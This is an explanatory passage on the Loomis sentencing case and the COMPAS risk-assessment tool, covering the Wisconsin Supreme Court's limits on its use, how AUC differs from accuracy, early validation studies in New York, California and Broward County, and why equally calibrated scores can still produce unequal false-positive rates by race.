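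Horne named the scores and Loomis's history as separate reasons, but they overlapped heavily. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) recounts that the assessment attached to Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests, four new arrests or charges while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. COMPAS uses facts like these to compute its risk scores. To the extent that the scores repeated the record, Horne was counting the same facts twice. The overlap also supports his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, because the record alone favored prison.

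Wisconsin's lawyers defended the score as one relevant fact among many. Schimel and Remington (2016), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, argued that a sentencing judge must consider public safety and rehabilitation, that COMPAS provides information on both, and that intuition is a poor substitute for that information. They pointed out that Horne had also discussed Loomis's upbringing, work history, drug treatment needs and failure to take responsibility. At oral argument, Remington conceded that the state did not want judges to give someone the maximum sentence for scoring a 10. While the case was pending, the state stopped including the scores in presentence reports.

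On July 13, 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in an opinion by Bradley. The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry written warnings about the tool's limits, including that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

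A judge can therefore mention a high score when refusing probation, as Horne did, provided the other reasons could justify the sentence without it.

### Wisconsin's own norm group

One of the required warnings, that COMPAS compares defendants to a national sample, was already out of date for new assessments. The corrections department had switched to Wisconsin norm groups on January 25, 2016, almost six months before the ruling. Department researchers had recommended comparing Wisconsin's offenders with one another after studying 17,593 assessments of people under community supervision and 3,546 of prisoners, all from 2012 and 2013. They attributed the lower scores of people under supervision and the higher scores of prisoners to the national group's mix of probationers, prisoners, parolees and people in jail.

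The new norm group for the main assessment had 76,776 members, about ten times as many as the national composite. The department used it to rank men against men and women against women, which Broward had not done. It expected scores to change only slightly and did not recalculate old ones, so Loomis's scores were still based on the national composite.

New norms change a person's rank, but they do not show whether higher-ranked people reoffend more often. The court was therefore right to warn that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

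The Wisconsin Department of Corrections kept using COMPAS despite the controversy. After news reports on the tool, the department told staff in a fact sheet, *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, that the assessment should not be "the sole or deciding factor" in sentencing and that the department did not expect to change how it used COMPAS. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the department still describes using COMPAS from intake onward to guide programs and supervision.

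## How well had COMPAS been tested before 2016?

By May 2016, researchers had tested COMPAS on people on probation in New York, parolees in California, men released from prison in New Jersey and people released from jail in Broward County. In most of these tests, people with higher recidivism scores had more new arrests. There was much less evidence on how well COMPAS predicted violence or missed court dates, or how well it worked for defendants awaiting trial. Few researchers had studied whether the scores were wrong in different ways for Black and white people.

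### What an AUC measures

Studies of risk scores usually report an AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A scale no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.00.

Suppose seven people have COMPAS scores. Two of them, with scores of 10 and 6, go on to reoffend. The other five, with scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, do not. Pairing each reoffender with each person who did not reoffend makes ten pairs. The person who scored 10 outranks all five, but the person who scored 6 outranks only two. The reoffender has the higher score in seven of the ten pairs, so the AUC is 0.70.

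Accuracy is the share of people for whom a prediction was right, and it depends on the cutoff score. If a court treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, its predictions will be correct for three of these seven people, or 43 percent. If it counts only scores of 8 or more, they will be correct for four. The AUC is 0.70 in both cases, but press accounts often mistakenly describe a result like this as "70 percent accurate".

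The Broward data that ProPublica published in 2016 show how much these measures can differ. If medium and high scores count as predictions of a new arrest within two years, and low scores as predictions of none, the predictions were right for 65 percent of 7,214 people. Predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been right for 55 percent. Of the people with medium or high scores, 61 percent had a new arrest, which ProPublica reported as how often the score "correctly predicted" recidivism. ProPublica's estimate of concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that also takes account of timing, was 0.636 for the three risk levels.

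There is no agreed standard for a good AUC. Brennan and colleagues (2009) cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or above is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate. According to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), by 2019 the company was calling anything above 0.64 "good". The company could therefore have described an AUC of 0.66 as low to moderate in 2009 and as good in 2019.

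### Tests on probation and parole

COMPAS's developers conducted the 2009 study themselves. Brennan and two colleagues analyzed data on 2,328 people entering probation and reported AUCs from 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the group, the outcome and the statistical model. They concluded that COMPAS predicted about as well as other major instruments. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, which offers some protection against bias when a company evaluates its own product, but reviewers seldom rerun an analysis.

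Researchers outside Northpointe ran the largest test, on people on parole in California. Farabee and colleagues published a validation study in 2010, and Zhang and colleagues reported on 91,334 parolees in 2014. The AUC was 0.70 for any new arrest and lower for arrests for violent offenses.

New York State published its own results in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012). The test was only partly independent, since Lansing worked for the state agency that had developed New York's version with Northpointe, and she thanked two of the company's researchers for their support and comments. She followed 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 and counted any new felony or misdemeanor arrest within two years. The rearrest rate was 16.9 percent for people rated low risk, 32.7 percent for medium risk and 53.8 percent for high risk. It rose at every step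 of the ten-point scale, from 9.1 percent at a score of 1 to 64.1 percent at a score of 10. The AUC was 0.71.

This is good evidence that the scale ranked New York's probationers in roughly the right order. Lansing also reported that the actual rearrest rates closely matched the "expected" ones, but she calculated the expected rates by fitting a curve to the same people's arrests. The match therefore shows that arrests rose smoothly with the score, not that anyone had forecast the rates in advance.

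Part of the AUC of 0.71 also came from the ease of distinguishing traffic offenders from everyone else. More than a quarter of the sample had been convicted under the traffic law, mostly for drunk driving, and only 15.9 percent of this group had a new arrest, compared with 40.9 percent of the others. Within each group, the AUC was 0.68. The scale also substantially overestimated the risk for people from their mid-forties onward and somewhat underestimated it for those aged 16 to 18.

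Lansing's study also lists six inputs to New York's version of the general recidivism score, and a person's friends are not among them. The inputs are criminal involvement, education and work problems, substance abuse, age at first arrest, current age, and the number of past arrests per year since the first.

Lansing did not evaluate the violence scale because the state's version had changed in July 2010, too recently for a two-year follow-up. The earlier version had given the lowest possible score to all 9,687 people in the sample who had no history of violence, and she acknowledged shortcomings in its predictive accuracy. Probation officers had nonetheless been using that scale in the state's supervision grid.

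### Broward County's test

The most detailed early test took place in the county that ProPublica later studied. Five Florida State University researchers matched the sheriff's 2009 assessments to jail records for *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* and found 5,575 people who had left jail before trial. They looked for new bookings only in that county's records, so they would have missed most arrests elsewhere.

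These are the percentages with a new arrest for any offense within 12 months, by level on the recidivism scale:

| Group | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18.1 | 38.4 | 61.0 |
| Men | 19.5 | 42.2 | 62.1 |
| Women | 11.2 | 19.6 | 51.3 |
| Black | 18.2 | 38.9 | 62.7 |
| White | 18.8 | 38.7 | 58.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.0 | 29.8 | 46.7 |

The researchers did not report an AUC, but the AUC calculated from their counts for the three risk levels is about 0.69, close to the results from New York and California.

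Broward used the same scale for both sexes, and medium-risk women were rearrested about as often as low-risk men. A judge who treated a medium score as a warning was therefore overestimating the danger from most of the women who received one.

Only 2,518 of the 5,575 people appear in the 12-month results, almost certainly because the jail records ended on June 22, 2010, so only people released by June 22, 2009 had a full 12 months of follow-up. That date falls 47 percent of the way through the year, and the 12-month group is 45 percent of the sample. The nine-month group fits the same pattern. The Florida State researchers explained instead that the others had already reoffended or missed court by then. This cannot be right, because 705 people had new arrests within three months, yet the six-month group is only 311 people smaller than the three-month group.

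If the calendar is the reason, the 12-month figures describe the people who left jail earliest and are probably sound. The mistaken explanation, that people who had already reoffended were dropped, would have made the later results meaningless.

The results for violence are harder to trust, because someone probably copied the wrong rows into one of the study's tables. The main table lists violent rearrest rates within 12 months of 3.0 percent for low risk, 4.8 percent for medium and 12.5 percent for high. Its rates for every follow-up period are identical to those listed elsewhere in the study for people booked on violent charges, who were only about a third of the sample. The rates also imply about 107 violent rearrests, while the study's overall count is 170.

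The breakdowns by age, sex and individual score suggest that the true rate of new violent arrests within a year was around 10 to 15 percent for people whom COMPAS rated high risk for violence. These people had more violent arrests than people with low scores, but by any of these figures, a large majority of them had none within a year.

The scale for missed court dates performed worst. Within 12 months, 11.7 percent of people rated low risk had failed to appear, compared with 18.0 percent of those rated medium risk and 17.2 percent of those rated high risk. The scale separated low-risk people from the rest but did not distinguish high risk from medium, and people who scored 10 missed court less often than people who scored 3.

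Even these rates are doubtful. Elsewhere the study reports that 62 percent of the whole sample failed to appear within 12 months, which is impossible if the rate was no higher than 18 percent at any risk level. The researchers may have used two definitions of failure to appear without saying so. They also could not tell whether a missed hearing belonged to the case that brought the person into the study or to an older one.

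The researchers nevertheless concluded that COMPAS had "high levels of accuracy" for all three outcomes. Their data support a favorable conclusion about general recidivism, a cautious one about violence and almost none about court appearance. The weak result on court appearance was a problem for Broward, because whether a defendant will return to court is one of the two main questions at a release hearing.

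### The people COMPAS was built for

The Florida State researchers found no earlier published study that had validated COMPAS for predicting missed court dates or new arrests before trial. By then, Broward County had been giving the assessment to people in its jail for more than two years. The researchers' own study only partly filled the gap, because it counted arrests for up to a year after release, even if the person's case had already closed.

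Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales using data on people entering probation or awaiting sentencing, but its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* presented the tool as suitable for people "at any point during their supervision". The guide suggested that pretrial programs might use only the failure-to-appear scales, the type of scale that had performed worst in Broward two years earlier.

Results from California's parolees and Broward's jail show that the general recidivism scale worked outside the group it was built on, at least for ranking people. But the same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different places. In New York, 53.8 percent of high-risk probationers had a new arrest within two years, while in Broward, 61.0 percent of high-risk people had one within a single year. An official who knew only the New York figures would have underestimated the risk in Broward.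 This is why the Florida State researchers recommended testing a tool in each place that adopts it. Wisconsin had still not finished its own testing when its supreme court ruled in July 2016.

The COMPAS name adds to the difficulty, because it covers more than one instrument. In a draft report for a county jail in New Mexico, Severson tested whether the custody levels that COMPAS assigned (minimum, medium or maximum) predicted rule-breaking inside the jail. Across 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024, the AUC was only 0.585. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier, much better ones, because those studies tested something different.

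The tool was probably COMPAS Classification, a separate product for managing jails that equivant describes in *An Examination of the COMPAS Classification*, although Severson says it was the familiar one with 137 questions. The New Mexico jail sorts people into nine custody levels, much like the eight in the decision tree that Wells's council had used in Michigan.

The result was weak even for that purpose. At least one infraction occurred in 9.9 percent of minimum-security bookings and 26.6 percent of maximum-security ones, but people in maximum security stayed almost three times as long, so their infraction rate per day in jail was only 17 percent higher. Reducing the scores to three levels probably lowered the AUC somewhat. These findings are not evidence for or against the recidivism scales.

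### Tests by race

The first warning about race came in 2008, when Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues published *The LSI-R and the Compas*. They studied 975 men released from New Jersey prisons between 1999 and 2002, looking at new offenses in the 12 months after release. They found that both COMPAS and the older LSI-R had "inconsistent validity" across ethnic and racial groups. The men left prison before Northpointe collected its 2004–2005 norms, so the study probably tested an early version of COMPAS.

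The Florida State researchers cited this study as evidence that COMPAS predicted as well as the LSI-R. That is compatible with what Fass and colleagues found but leaves out their main concern, that neither tool worked equally well for everyone.

Northpointe's 2009 study found only a small difference in predictive accuracy between races, with a concordance of 0.69 for white people and 0.67 for Black people. Lansing's tables cover age, county and type of conviction, but not race. The psychologist Sarah Desmarais and her colleague Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk assessment tools in 2013 and found no substantial set of studies on racial bias, and Desmarais told ProPublica that the data did not exist.

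Florida State did test COMPAS for differences by race, and it seemed to pass. Black and white people with the same risk level had new arrests at similar rates, as the table above shows. The rates for Hispanic people were lower, but fewer than 30 were in the high-risk group. A judge could therefore read a "high" score in roughly the same way for Black and white defendants.

A scale can pass this test and still make very different mistakes about two groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of high-risk people and 20 percent of low-risk people reoffend. The only difference is that the scale rates 50 of the 100 people in group A as high risk, but only 20 of the 100 in group B:

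| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |

In group A, the scale rated 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend as high risk, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In group B, it rated 8 of 72 such people as high risk, or 11 percent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to be rated high risk in group A, even though people rated high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Among people who do reoffend, the scale rated 25 percent as low risk in group A and 57 percent in group B.

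ProPublica found that error rates differed by race in Broward County's COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had medium or high scores. Among those who were arrested again, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had low scores. Northpointe replied that the scale was equally accurate for both races, and that the error rates differed because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

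Both sets of figures can be correct. In ProPublica's data, among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, so those scores indicated nearly the same likelihood of arrest for both groups. Among all defendants, the rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. When overall rates differ this much, an imperfect scale whose scores indicate the same likelihood of arrest for both groups will generally produce unequal error rates.

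Northpointe's reply explains the difference but doesn't make it harmless, because a Black defendant who would not have reoffended was still about twice as likely as a white one to go before a judge with an elevated score. Northpointe also treated arrests as a fair measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the recorded gap in reoffending is due to policing, and neither Florida State's test nor ProPublica's could detect this.

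The Florida State researchers had each person's race, score and later arrests. They could have calculated the same error rates in 2010, but they reported only the rearrest rates within each risk level.
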